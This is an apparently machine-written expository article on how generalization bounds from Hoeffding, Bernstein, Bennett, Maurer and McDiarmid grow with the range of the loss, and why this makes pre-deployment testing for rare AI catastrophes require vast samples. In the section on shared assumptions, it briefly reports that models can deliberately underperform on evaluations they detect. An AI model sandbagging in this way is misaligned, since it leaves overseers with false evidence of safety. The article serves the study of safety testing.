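# How generalization bounds depend on the range of the loss, and what this means for rare catastrophes

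## What a generalization bound promises and where the loss range enters

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how badly a model will do on average on new cases, given how it did on a finite sample. These bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to some data also works on new data. Researchers use them to choose sample sizes, compare models and, in recent work on AI safety, calculate what a test can establish about a system before its release.

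The standard bounds grow in proportion to the gap between the smallest and largest possible loss. For a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, the gap is 1 and easy to overlook. For a system that can, very rarely, cause a disaster, the gap is the size of the loss from that disaster, and the bound is too large to be useful at any sample size a tester could realistically collect.

### Loss, risk and the sample

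A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Here losses are never negative, and zero means that nothing went wrong. Seldin (2026), in the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire has a loss of 3,000,000, a false alarm a loss of 2,000, and a correct prediction a loss of 0. If the same alarm were in a house worth 10,000,000, a missed fire would have a loss of 10,000,000, so the loss depends on who uses the prediction and for what.

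The loss range, written B, is the largest possible loss minus the smallest. For the alarm in the cheaper house, B is 3,000,000. Most writing on binary classification uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. B is then 1, so it drops out of the formulas, which is one reason it is easy to forget.

A model's risk is its expected loss on a new case, meaning its average loss over an endless run of cases. A tester can't observe the risk, but can measure the empirical risk, which is the average loss on n sampled cases. To relate the two, the theory assumes independent sampling, in which every case comes from the same source and no case influences which others are drawn. Without independence, a large sample can contain very little information. For example, a thousand near-copies of one case are about as informative as a single copy.

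A bound also involves ε, the allowed gap between risk and empirical risk, and δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails. A typical bound is that the risk is at most the empirical risk plus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A tester who fixes any two of n, ε and δ can work out the third.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" asserts

A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and no theorem will help someone who has to estimate the coin's bias from that sample. The bound's δ caps the probability of drawing a sample this misleading. That probability concerns the sample, since the risk is a fixed number, unknown but not random. Seldin warns that the usual way of writing the bound, as an upper limit on the risk, makes this easy to miss. Seldin's more careful reading is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk does not fall below the risk by more than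 ε.

If a thousand laboratories each draw their own sample and test the same system with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 will publish a false limit. Those laboratories cannot tell from their own data that their limits are false.

The 95% thus describes the method before the data arrive. This is the statistician Jerzy Neyman's view, and Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, explain it through betting: it is safe to offer 19 to 1 odds on the result until someone has seen the observations. There is some dispute about what to say afterwards. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026) describes the usual position, that a finished interval either contains the truth or does not, and the persistent wish to attach a probability to it anyway. On the usual position, a tester who reports a risk below some level "at 95% confidence" has not shown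 that the system is safe with probability 95%.

The bound concerns an average, so it does not determine the outcome of any single case. It can also fail with probability up to δ, and when it does, it does not limit how far the true average exceeds it. A δ of 0.05 is five million times larger than a catastrophe probability of one in a hundred million. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, states more generally that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but may miss rare events.

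### The union bound

So far we have considered only one model. Usually a developer has many and picks the one that did best on the sample. That model's score is then too optimistic, because among many mediocre models, one will probably have scored well by luck.

The standard fix is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, uses it by giving each candidate model a share of the allowed failure probability δ. With 500 candidates and a total δ of 0.05, each candidate gets 0.0001. If each candidate's bound fails with probability at most 0.0001, the probability that any of the 500 fails is at most 0.05. So with probability at least 0.95, the bound holds for the winner, however the developer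 chose it.

Testing many candidates takes only modestly more data, because in the standard bounds the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dividing a δ of 0.05 equally among 500 candidates gives each 0.0001, which raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 9.2, so 500 candidates need about three times as much data as one. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget" and notes that the tester may divide it unevenly, provided they do so before seeing the data. The count of candidates must include the models that lost, as well as any that other groups tried on the same public data set if the choice drew on their results.

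The logarithm also becomes a problem when there are very many candidates. Sutherland counts every network that fits in 100 megabytes as a separate candidate, and finds that guaranteeing an error within 0.2 of the best, with a probability of only one half, would take about 28 billion samples. That calculation has B = 1, so the large sample requirement comes entirely from the number of models. The loss range is a separate problem. A tester who runs one finished model on fresh cases needs no correction for selection, but B still has its full effect on the bound.

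The union bound also lets a tester combine a bound for ordinary losses with a separate bound for catastrophes. If each bound has a failure probability of at most 0.025, both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

### Why the bound must grow with the range

Suppose a tester records losses in kroner, and a colleague converts the records to tenths of a krone, so every loss becomes ten times larger. The empirical risk, the risk and the gap between them all grow tenfold. The sample is the same, so the gap is exactly as likely to exceed 10ε in the new units as it was to exceed ε in the old ones. If ε was the smallest margin that worked at 95% confidence in kroner, the smallest that works in tenths is 10ε.

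Suppose a method uses only n, δ and B, and must work for every possible pattern of losses within the range. Multiplying the losses by B turns every pattern with range 1 into a pattern with range B, and dividing by B turns it back. The smallest margin the method can guarantee for range B is therefore B times the smallest for range 1, and no improvement in the proof can remove the factor of B.

If the range B of the loss and the margin ε grow in proportion, the required sample size doesn't change. The range becomes a problem when ordinary losses determine ε while a catastrophe determines B. Suppose the owner of the fire alarm wants to know its expected cost per night to within 100 kroner. If false alarms were the only possible mistake, B would be 2,000 kroner, or 20 times the margin. Missed fires raise B to 3,000,000 kroner, or 30,000 times the margin. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known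 bound that uses only the range, the sample size grows with the square of B/ε. Allowing for a missed fire therefore multiplies the required sample by more than two million, even if the house is almost certain never to burn. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance of the losses, avoids part of this increase.

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, note that most generalization bounds hold only for losses with a fixed ceiling. They add that this ceiling typically has nothing to do with the statistics of the problem and is assumed so that the standard tools apply. Without a ceiling, they say, the main challenge is probably that the loss can take arbitrarily large values with arbitrarily small probability. Setting the ceiling B to the loss from the worst catastrophe makes the standard theorems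 valid again, but the difficulty remains because B is then very large.

The same factor appears in current work. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the performance of language models after training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The range of the reward multiplies the entire margin. The paper bounds accuracy, so that range is 1, and its guarantees lie within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, which is a good result. Applying the same theorem to a score that one outcome can lower by a million would turn a margin of 0.1 into 100,000.

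### Two senses of "vacuous"

Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is true and tells them nothing, and they mean two different things by this.

In the strict sense, a bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible loss, so it adds no information. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) calls a bound of 2 on a classification error "useless but valid", and compares bounds by how many samples each needs to become nonvacuous. For a long time, bounds for neural networks were usually vacuous. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained nonvacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens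 of thousands of training examples.

In the practical sense, a bound is vacuous if it is too large to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Every strictly vacuous bound is also practically vacuous, but the reverse does not hold, and writers sometimes confuse the two. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports bounds between 0.822 and 0.918 for fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2, and 1.071 for a variant with more adjustable parameters. It proposes to count any bound below 1 as a certificate of safety. A bound of 0.918 passes the strict test, but it is consistent with almost any level of performance, so it is hard to see what it certifies.

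The two senses differ much more when a catastrophe is possible. If the worst outcome has a loss of 1,000,000, then a bound of 900,000 on the risk is not vacuous in the strict sense. Neither is a bound of 1,000, which is 0.1% of the range and equivalent to an excellent bound of 0.001 on a zero-one scale. Yet if ordinary losses never exceed 1, a bound of 1,000 on the average loss is useless for making decisions.

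### The worked example

One example, with the same numbers each time, makes it possible to compare the bounds. An AI system handles a stream of separate episodes.

- In an ordinary episode the loss lies between 0 and 1.
- With probability p = 10⁻⁸, one in a hundred million, an episode ends in a catastrophe that costs B = 1,000,000.
- The tester wants to bound the risk to within ε = 0.1, at 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

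Catastrophes add 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01 to the risk, a tenth of the allowed gap, so this system meets the tester's standard. But the tester does not know p and has to find out from the sample.

A sample of a million episodes contains no catastrophe about 99 times in 100, and the empirical risk then misses the 0.01 that catastrophes contribute to the true risk. In nearly all the remaining cases the sample contains exactly one, which adds 1,000,000/1,000,000 = 1 to the average, a hundred times the true contribution. A worse system can also produce a sample with no catastrophes. If p were 10⁻⁶, catastrophes would add 1 to the risk, ten times the allowed gap, and a million episodes would still contain none 37% of the time. A valid bound has to allow for that system as well. To show that catastrophes add at most 0.1 to the risk, the tester must rule out every p above 10⁻⁷.

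The ordinary losses have a range only ten times ε, so a few hundred episodes are enough for them. The sample sizes worth comparing are therefore those for the catastrophe part of the loss, which equals 1,000,000 when a catastrophe occurs and 0 otherwise. Giving this part all of ε and δ makes the sample size from every bound slightly too small, since in practice the ordinary part would need a share of both.

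### Assumptions that the bounds share

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three things that any safety claim based on testing needs. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and success must carry over beyond the particular items in the test. Generalization bounds deal with sample size. For the other two, they assume that the sample resembles deployment, and this assumption can fail in several ways. Seldin gives an example of feedback, in which a program that predicts network congestion invalidates its own predictions once operators use them to reroute traffic. Zhu and colleagues exclude from their analysis environments that shift between training and deployment, such as live online tools. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect, in which case the tester has sampled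 behaviour that will not recur in deployment.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) extends its guarantees to tests whose cases differ from deployment in a known way. This extension does not cover unknown differences, and a larger sample from the wrong source does not correct for them.

The bounds also assume that whoever scores the sample recognizes catastrophes. Kaur stresses that the scoring rule defines the event and hence its rate, so a stricter judge finds a higher rate of harm in the same model. In tests of language models the judge is often another language model, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* adapts its method to such imperfect labels. In the worked example, a judge that misses half of all catastrophes records them at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and puts their contribution to the risk at 0.005 instead of 0.01.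 The bound is still mathematically correct, but it now limits the recorded losses, and the real losses from catastrophes are twice as large. A tester who knew the judge's miss rate could correct for it, but measuring that rate requires real catastrophes to test the judge on, and for the events that matter most there may be none.

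## 1924–1963: From Bernstein's variance bound to Hoeffding's range bound

In the 1920s, the mathematician Sergei Bernstein published a bound that uses the variance of the losses as well as their range. George Bennett sharpened it in 1962. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, published a year later, uses only the range and handles rare catastrophes much worse than Bernstein's bound.

The variance, written σ², is the average squared distance between a loss and its expected value. It can be small even when the range is large. In the worked example, the catastrophe part of the loss has a range of 1,000,000 and a variance of about 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000² = 10,000. Another loss with the same range could have a variance as high as 250 billion.

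### The order of events

*A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables* (Maurer, 2003) traces bounds of this kind back to Bienaymé and Chebyshev in the nineteenth century. Their inequality says that the average of n independent losses, each with variance σ², differs from its expectation by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(nε²). It does not require the loss to have an upper limit. But the sample size it requires grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes fifty times as much data. Dividing δ among 500 candidate models, as the union bound requires, takes 500 times as much.

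Bernstein showed that if the losses also have an upper limit, the failure probability falls exponentially as n grows. The required sample size then depends on ln(1/δ), so going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as much data. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, reprinted in Hoeffding's collected works (1994), cites Bernstein's work in a 1924 paper, a 1927 book and a 1937 note. Bernstein's method of proof is now often named after Herman Chernoff, who used it in 1952.

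Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains three main theorems for independent losses. One uses the range and the mean, one uses the range alone, and one uses the variance as well. Maurer ranks the variance theorem above Bennett's inequality, which is stronger than Bernstein's. So the paper included the best variance bound of its day, but people came to use the name "Hoeffding's inequality" for the range-only bound.

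Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on the three theorems until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. Such factors tighten the range-only bound, but its margin still grows in proportion to B.

### Why the range-only form became the default

A tester usually knows the range before collecting any data, because whoever chose the loss function also chose its largest and smallest values. The variance depends on how often each loss occurs, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, point out that the right-hand side of Bennett's inequality contains a variance that nobody can observe. Replacing the variance with an estimate from the sample requires a further theorem, and machine learning researchers did not have a convenient one until 2007–2009.

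The range-only form also loses little in ordinary classification. If a model is wrong 40% of the time, its zero-one loss has a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for any loss with a range of 1, so using the exact variance would narrow the margin by only about 2%. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the margin would narrow by about 40%, which is useful but rarely changes a decision.

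Maurer and Pontil point out that Hoeffding's margin is the same for every model, no matter how much its losses vary. This makes it a poor guide for a developer comparing many models, some of which may fail rarely and badly.

### The derivation

The proof has four steps, and B enters in only one of them. The version here covers the direction that matters for safety, where the empirical risk is far below the true risk. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses on the n sampled cases, R the true risk, and D the total shortfall, which is the sum of the differences R − Xᵢ. The empirical risk is at least ε below R exactly when D ≥ nε.

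The first step uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches a level t is at most its expectation divided by t. The catastrophe loss in the worked example has an expectation of 0.01, so the probability of a loss of 1,000,000 is at most 0.01/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, which is also the exact probability. But Seldin shows that for an average of n losses, the bound from Markov's inequality does not improve as n grows.

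The remedy is to apply Markov's inequality to exp(λD), where λ is any positive number. The exponential is never negative, and it reaches exp(λnε) exactly when D reaches nε, so

P(D ≥ nε) ≤ E[exp(λD)] / exp(λnε).

This is the exponential-moment method, also called Chernoff's method. Bernstein, Bennett and Hoeffding all relied on it.

The second step requires the cases to be independent. Because D is a sum, exp(λD) is a product with one factor per case, and independence makes the expectation of this product equal the product of the expectations.

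The third step limits each factor, and the range comes in at this point. Hoeffding's lemma concerns a variable Z that has expectation zero and always lies between a and b:

E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).

The proof compares the curve exp(λz) with the straight line joining its ends at z = a and z = b. The curve bends upwards, so it lies below the line between those points. Moving all the probability to the two endpoints, while keeping the expectation at zero, therefore cannot decrease the left-hand side. This leaves a variable with two possible values. The logarithm of its exponential moment is a function of u = λ(b − a) that has value and slope zero at u = 0. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so the function never exceeds u²/8.

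In the fourth step the tester chooses λ. With B in place of b − a, the n factors together give

P(D ≥ nε) ≤ exp(nλ²B²/8 − nλε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε/B², where it equals exp(−2nε²/B²). As Seldin notes, the tester can fix this λ before seeing the sample because it depends only on ε and B. If it depended on the data, the tester would need a union bound over the possible values of λ.

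### How the sample size grows with the range

Setting exp(−2nε²/B²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by no more than

ε = B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin grows in proportion to B. Solving for the sample size instead gives

n = B² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

Doubling the largest possible loss while keeping ε fixed therefore quadruples the required sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tester in the worked example needs 150 episodes if B = 1. If B = 1,000,000, the tester needs 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which would take about 4,700 years at a thousand episodes per second. A more realistic sample of a million episodes gives a margin of about 1,224, which is vacuous in the practical sense.

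A tester who wants a limit in both directions applies the inequality twice and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the number of episodes from 150 to 185. Hoeffding also proved that the bound holds for sampling without replacement from a finite collection, as when a tester draws questions from a fixed library and never repeats one. Seldin explains that if the cases drawn so far have an unusually low average, the remaining cases have a higher one, which pulls later draws back towards the true mean. The factor B² is the same with or without replacement.

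### The loss for which the lemma is nearly tight

Hoeffding's lemma must hold for every loss with range B, so the worst case determines the constant. The straight-line step is exact when the loss takes only its two extreme values. Replacing q(1 − q) with 1/4 is almost exact when, in addition, the extremes are equally likely and λB is small. The worst case is therefore a loss that equals 0 or B with equal probability.

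The proof in the lecture notes *Hoeffding's Inequality and Corollary* uses this coin. It shows that a variable with mean zero that lies between −c and c has an exponential moment no larger than that of a fair coin, whose value is equally likely to be c or −c. Comparing two power series term by term then bounds the coin's exponential moment by exp(λ²c²/2), which gives Hoeffding's lemma for a range of 2c.

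A fair coin of this kind has variance B²/4, the highest possible for a loss with range B. Hoeffding's bound is what the method would give for a normal (bell-shaped) variable with that variance. The bound is not far off for an actual fair coin. Hoeffding's formula gives 150 samples, compared with about 68 from the normal approximation, and most of the difference comes from Markov's inequality.

The catastrophe loss in the worked example also takes only its two extreme values, but one of them has probability 10⁻⁸ instead of one half. Hoeffding's sample size is the right order of magnitude for a system that causes a disaster in half of its episodes. Such a system is obviously unacceptable, but a method that uses only the range cannot rule it out in advance, so the tester has to collect enough data to estimate that system's average loss to within 0.1.

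### Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities

Bernstein's proof follows the same four steps with a different lemma. Instead of drawing a straight line above the exponential, it expands the exponential as a power series. The quadratic term produces the variance. After it, each term is at most λB/3 times the one before, so the rest add up to no more than a geometric series. In Seldin's version the result is

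E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λB/3))),

for any λ below 3/B. When λ is very small the denominator is close to 2, and the range drops out. Choosing the best λ gives a margin with two terms:

ε = √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The first term has the same form as Hoeffding's margin, but with the true variance in place of the largest possible variance. The range appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so for a large enough sample the range hardly affects the bound.

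The variance term is larger than the range term when n exceeds B² ln(1/δ)/(18σ²). For a catastrophe with cost B and a small probability p, the variance is close to pB², so B cancels and the threshold is about ln(1/δ)/(18p). At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the expected number of catastrophes in a sample of this size is about one sixth. For p = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 17 million episodes. At the same confidence level, the range term is almost exactly B/n for any n, which is the amount by which a single catastrophe raises the sample average.

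Bernstein's margin is smaller than Hoeffding's once n exceeds 2 ln(1/δ)/(9(1 − 2σ/B)²). At 95% confidence, this takes about 1,600 cases for a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time and five for one that is wrong 10% of the time. For the fair coin, σ is B/2, so Bernstein's margin is never smaller. For the catastrophe loss, it is smaller from the first episode. According to Maurer and Pontil, the ratio of Bernstein's margin to Hoeffding's approaches 2σ/B as n grows. In the worked example, σ is 100 and B is 1,000,000, so Bernstein's margin approaches 1/5,000 of Hoeffding's.

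Bennett kept more of the exponential series than Bernstein did. His inequality puts the probability of a deviation of ε at no more than

exp(−n (σ²/B²) h(Bε/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

Bernstein's bound follows from this by replacing h with a simpler function that is never larger. Maurer and Pontil name the two-term formula after Bennett because it follows from his inequality. Textbooks also state Bernstein's inequality in a slightly weaker form, exp(−nε²/(2σ² + 2Bε/3)), which requires a sample about a fifth larger in the worked example.

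### Which direction a safety claim needs

A tester who wants to call a system safe has to worry about a sample that makes it look better than it is. If a very good system happens to cause its one catastrophe during the test, the developer may have to do months of further work, but the test does not lead to a false claim of safety.

For losses that are never negative, these two errors arise differently. A loss with an expectation of 0.01 can exceed it by almost 1,000,000 but can fall below it by at most 0.01. One enormous loss can therefore make the average much too high, but no single case can make it much too low. The range term in Bernstein's bound allows for enormous single deviations, which these losses can have only above their expectation.

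Seldin's statement of Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this by including in its second term only the largest amount by which a loss can fall below its expectation. For non-negative losses, that amount is at most the expectation. With 0.01 in place of 1,000,000, the second term at six million episodes is less than two billionths.

Maurer's inequality goes further and does without a ceiling on the loss. For independent, non-negative losses from the same source,

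P(risk − empirical risk ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2E[X²])),

where E[X²] is the second moment, the expected square of the loss. The proof is a few lines long, and Maurer credits Colin McDiarmid with suggesting it. For any x that is not negative, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Putting βX in place of x, with β positive, and taking expectations limits the exponential moment in terms of E[X] and E[X²], and the rest is the usual method with the best β. A huge loss causes no trouble because it makes exp(−βX) nearly zero. In the other direction the relevant quantity is exp(βX), which explodes.

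So the bound helps only in one direction. Maurer also derives a version for the case where the sample average is too high, but it contains the square of the distance between the ceiling and the expectation. In the worked example, this version would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, four times as many as Hoeffding's inequality. Someone who wanted to prove that a system is more dangerous than a stated level would do better with Bernstein's or Bennett's bound, despite the range term.

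Maurer's bound is slightly weaker than the one-sided form of Bernstein's inequality when all the losses have the same expectation, and becomes stronger only when the expectations are widely scattered or the deviations are large. Maurer wondered whether it would have any practical use beyond teaching. *Some Bounds on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Nonnegative Random Variables* (From, 2010) derives further bounds for the same setting and compares them with Maurer's and Bernstein's. For a rare catastrophe, Maurer's bound and the one-sided Bernstein bound give practically the same number, and Maurer's is easier to prove.

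### The worked example with a known variance

Suppose the tester learns that the variance of the catastrophe loss is 10,000 and still wants a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence.

| Bound | What the tester must know | Margin at 1 million episodes | Episodes for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | 1,224 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chebyshev | variance | 0.45 | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| Bernstein | variance and range | 1.24 | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
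| Bennett | variance and range | 0.85 | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Maurer, one-sided | second moment | 0.24 | 6.0 × 10⁶ |

Chebyshev's inequality, the oldest in the table, requires slightly fewer episodes than Bernstein's here, but only because the confidence level is modest. At 99.9% confidence, Chebyshev's requires a billion episodes and Bernstein's about 49 million. Hoeffding's figure is 25 million times Maurer's, which is the ratio of the highest variance possible with this range to the actual variance.

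Six million episodes is a feasible test for some systems, but the number is misleading. A system with p = 10⁻⁸ would get through the test without a catastrophe about 94% of the time, and a system with p = 10⁻⁷, the limit of what the tester can accept, would do so 55% of the time. The tester excludes the worse system by taking the variance as given, since that system's variance would be 100,000.

For a loss that is B with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p)B². Knowing B and the variance is therefore enough to calculate p, and then pB, the catastrophe's contribution to the risk. If B is 1,000,000 and the variance is 10,000, that contribution is about 0.01. If catastrophes vary in severity, the variance no longer determines p exactly, but the tester would still need to know how often the most severe ones occur to calculate the variance. For rare catastrophes, a bound that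 requires a known variance assumes most of what the test was supposed to establish.

Maurer's paper also contains a way around this. Since no loss exceeds B, the second moment is at most B times the expectation, which gives

P(risk − empirical risk ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2BR)).

Maurer notes that this bound is stronger than Hoeffding's inequality whenever the risk R is below B/4. The bound contains the unknown risk, but a tester can solve for it. If a sample contains no catastrophe, the empirical risk of the catastrophe part is zero, so the gap between true and empirical risk is R. The probability of such a sample is at most exp(−nR/(2B)), which is less than δ for any R above 2B ln(1/δ)/n. The tester can therefore reject every R above that value without knowing the variance.

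The sample size for a limit of ε is now 2B ln(1/δ)/ε, which grows in proportion to B instead of B². In the worked example, this is about 60 million episodes, all free of catastrophes. That is ten times the figure in the table, but it does not require knowing p in advance. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution reduces the number of episodes to 30 million.

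## 1971–2002: Uniform convergence and McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities apply to a model that the tester fixed before drawing the sample. They can fail completely for a model that a learning algorithm chooses by looking at the sample. Between 1971 and 2002, learning theorists found several ways to handle such models. All of the resulting bounds still depended on the range B of the loss, and most added another term multiplied by B.

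### Why a bound for a fixed model fails for a chosen one

Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, describe an algorithm that gives the recorded answer for any case in its sample and answers 1 for every other case, so its empirical risk is zero. If new cases never repeat old ones, its true risk is the error rate of always answering 1, which could be 50%. Someone who applied Hoeffding's inequality to a sample of 1,000 cases would conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true risk is below 4%.

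The proof of Hoeffding's inequality fails for the chosen model at the step that uses independence. Sutherland explains that the model depends on every case in the sample, so its losses on those cases are no longer independent of each other.

Rare catastrophes make this effect hard to notice. Suppose a developer has ten candidate systems, each with a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶ per episode, ten times what the tester in the worked example can accept. The developer runs each system through its own million episodes. Each has a 37% chance of finishing without a catastrophe, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of these unsafe systems will look safe.

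The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every model in a class H at the same time. If no model in H has a risk more than ε above its empirical risk, then neither does the model the algorithm chooses, however it chooses it.

### Finite classes

For a class with finitely many models, the union bound is enough. Give each of the |H| models a failure probability of δ/|H| in Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

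risk ≤ empirical risk + B √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2n)).

At most 2^1,000,000 models can be described in 10⁶ bits (125 kilobytes, which is tiny by current standards), and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 3.5 × 10⁷ samples if B = 1. If B = 1,000,000, it requires 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which would take about a billion years to collect at a thousand samples per second.

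Allowing a choice among all these models multiplies the required sample size by about 230,000 compared with a single fixed model, and the range of the loss multiplies it by another 10¹². The confidence level hardly matters, because ln(1/δ) adds only 3 to the 693,000.

These figures bound the gap between the risk and the empirical risk. A developer may also want a guarantee that the risk of the model with the lowest empirical risk is within ε of the lowest risk in the class. Sutherland's version of that guarantee has twice the margin, because the chosen model's empirical risk may be too low while the best model's is too high. It therefore needs four times as many samples to reach the same ε.

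### Infinite classes: Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant

The finite-class bound is useless for a class with infinitely many models, such as all the rules that answer "yes" when a measurement exceeds some threshold. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that a bound can instead depend on the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers the class can produce on a finite set of cases. On n distinct measurements, the threshold rules can produce only n + 1 patterns, because moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring measurements does not change any answer.

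Their argument uses a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If a model's empirical risk on the real sample is off by more than ε, then with probability at least one half it also differs by more than ε/2 from the average on the second sample, provided n is not too small. It is therefore enough to compare two averages over 2n cases, on which the class has only finitely many patterns. For each pattern, the proof swaps cases between the two samples at random. Each swap changes the difference between the averages by an amount in proportion to the loss range, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the total. For a loss that is either 0 or B, the result is

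P(some model's empirical risk is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 S(2n) exp(−nε²/(8B²)),

where S(2n) is the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on 2n cases.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern. If it is a finite number d, S(2n) grows no faster than nᵈ, and the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than S(2n) grows. For threshold rules d is 1, and at the usual ε and δ the formula gives about 11,500 samples for B = 1 and about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for B = 1,000,000. The sample size increases by a factor of about 3B², rather than B², because a larger sample also allows more patterns.

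In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced the framework now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. A class is learnable if an algorithm can reach any chosen ε and δ, whatever the source of the cases, with a manageable sample size and running time. Valiant's learner tries to recover an unknown yes-or-no rule from noise-free examples, and its error is the probability of a wrong answer. All errors count equally, so B is 1 and does not appear in the bounds.

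### Haussler's extension to general losses

David Haussler's 1992 extension of PAC learning made the range of the loss explicit again. It allowed any kind of outcome, any set of possible actions, and any loss between 0 and a fixed ceiling. One of its examples was medical diagnosis, where the loss from a wrong diagnosis depends on how serious the consequences are, so one error can be far worse than another.

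Haussler measured the gap between risk and empirical risk in two ways. For the ordinary difference, the sample size grows with B². For a relative measure, which divides the difference by the sum of the risk, the empirical risk and a small constant ν, it grows only with B. For a finite class, the probability that this ratio exceeds a level α for any model is at most

4|H| exp(−α²νn/(2B)).

In the worked example, suppose the chosen model caused no catastrophe in the sample, so the empirical risk of the catastrophe part is zero. With α = 1/2 and ν = 0.1, a ratio below α means the true risk from catastrophes is below 0.1. Guaranteeing this for models of 10⁶ bits takes about 5.5 × 10¹³ samples, about 600,000 times fewer than the finite-class bound requires. As with Maurer's bound, the improvement comes from the fact that a small expectation keeps the variance small. The improvement shrinks as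 the empirical risk grows, and the required sample is still far larger than anyone could collect.

### McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages, but learning theory also requires bounds on more complicated functions of the sample, such as the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over a class. Colin McDiarmid published the standard tool for this in 1989.

Let f be any function of n independent cases X₁, …, Xₙ. Suppose that replacing the i-th case by any other, and leaving the rest alone, never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then

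P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The cases don't have to come from the same source, and f can be as complicated as one likes.

Raginsky and Sason (2014) give the full proof in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*. In it, an observer sees the data one case at a time. Before seeing any, the observer's best forecast of f is its expectation, E[f]. After each case, the observer revises the forecast by averaging f over the cases still hidden. After the last case the forecast equals f, so f − E[f] is the sum of the n revisions.

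Given the earlier cases, each revision has an expectation of zero, because a forecast expected to rise would already have been too low. The i-th revision also lies in an interval no wider than cᵢ. Because the cases are independent, changing the i-th case does not change the distribution of the hidden cases. For any outcome of the hidden cases, the change moves f by at most cᵢ, so it also moves the average of f over the hidden cases by at most cᵢ.

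Hoeffding's lemma applies to each revision, with cᵢ in place of the range. We bound the last revision's exponential moment by exp(λ²cₙ²/8), then do the same for each earlier revision in turn. The product of these bounds is exp(λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8), and Chernoff's method with λ = 4t/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) gives the result.

The older Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses only the fact that a revision is at most cᵢ in either direction. This allows an interval of width 2cᵢ, so the exponent is a quarter as large as in McDiarmid's inequality.

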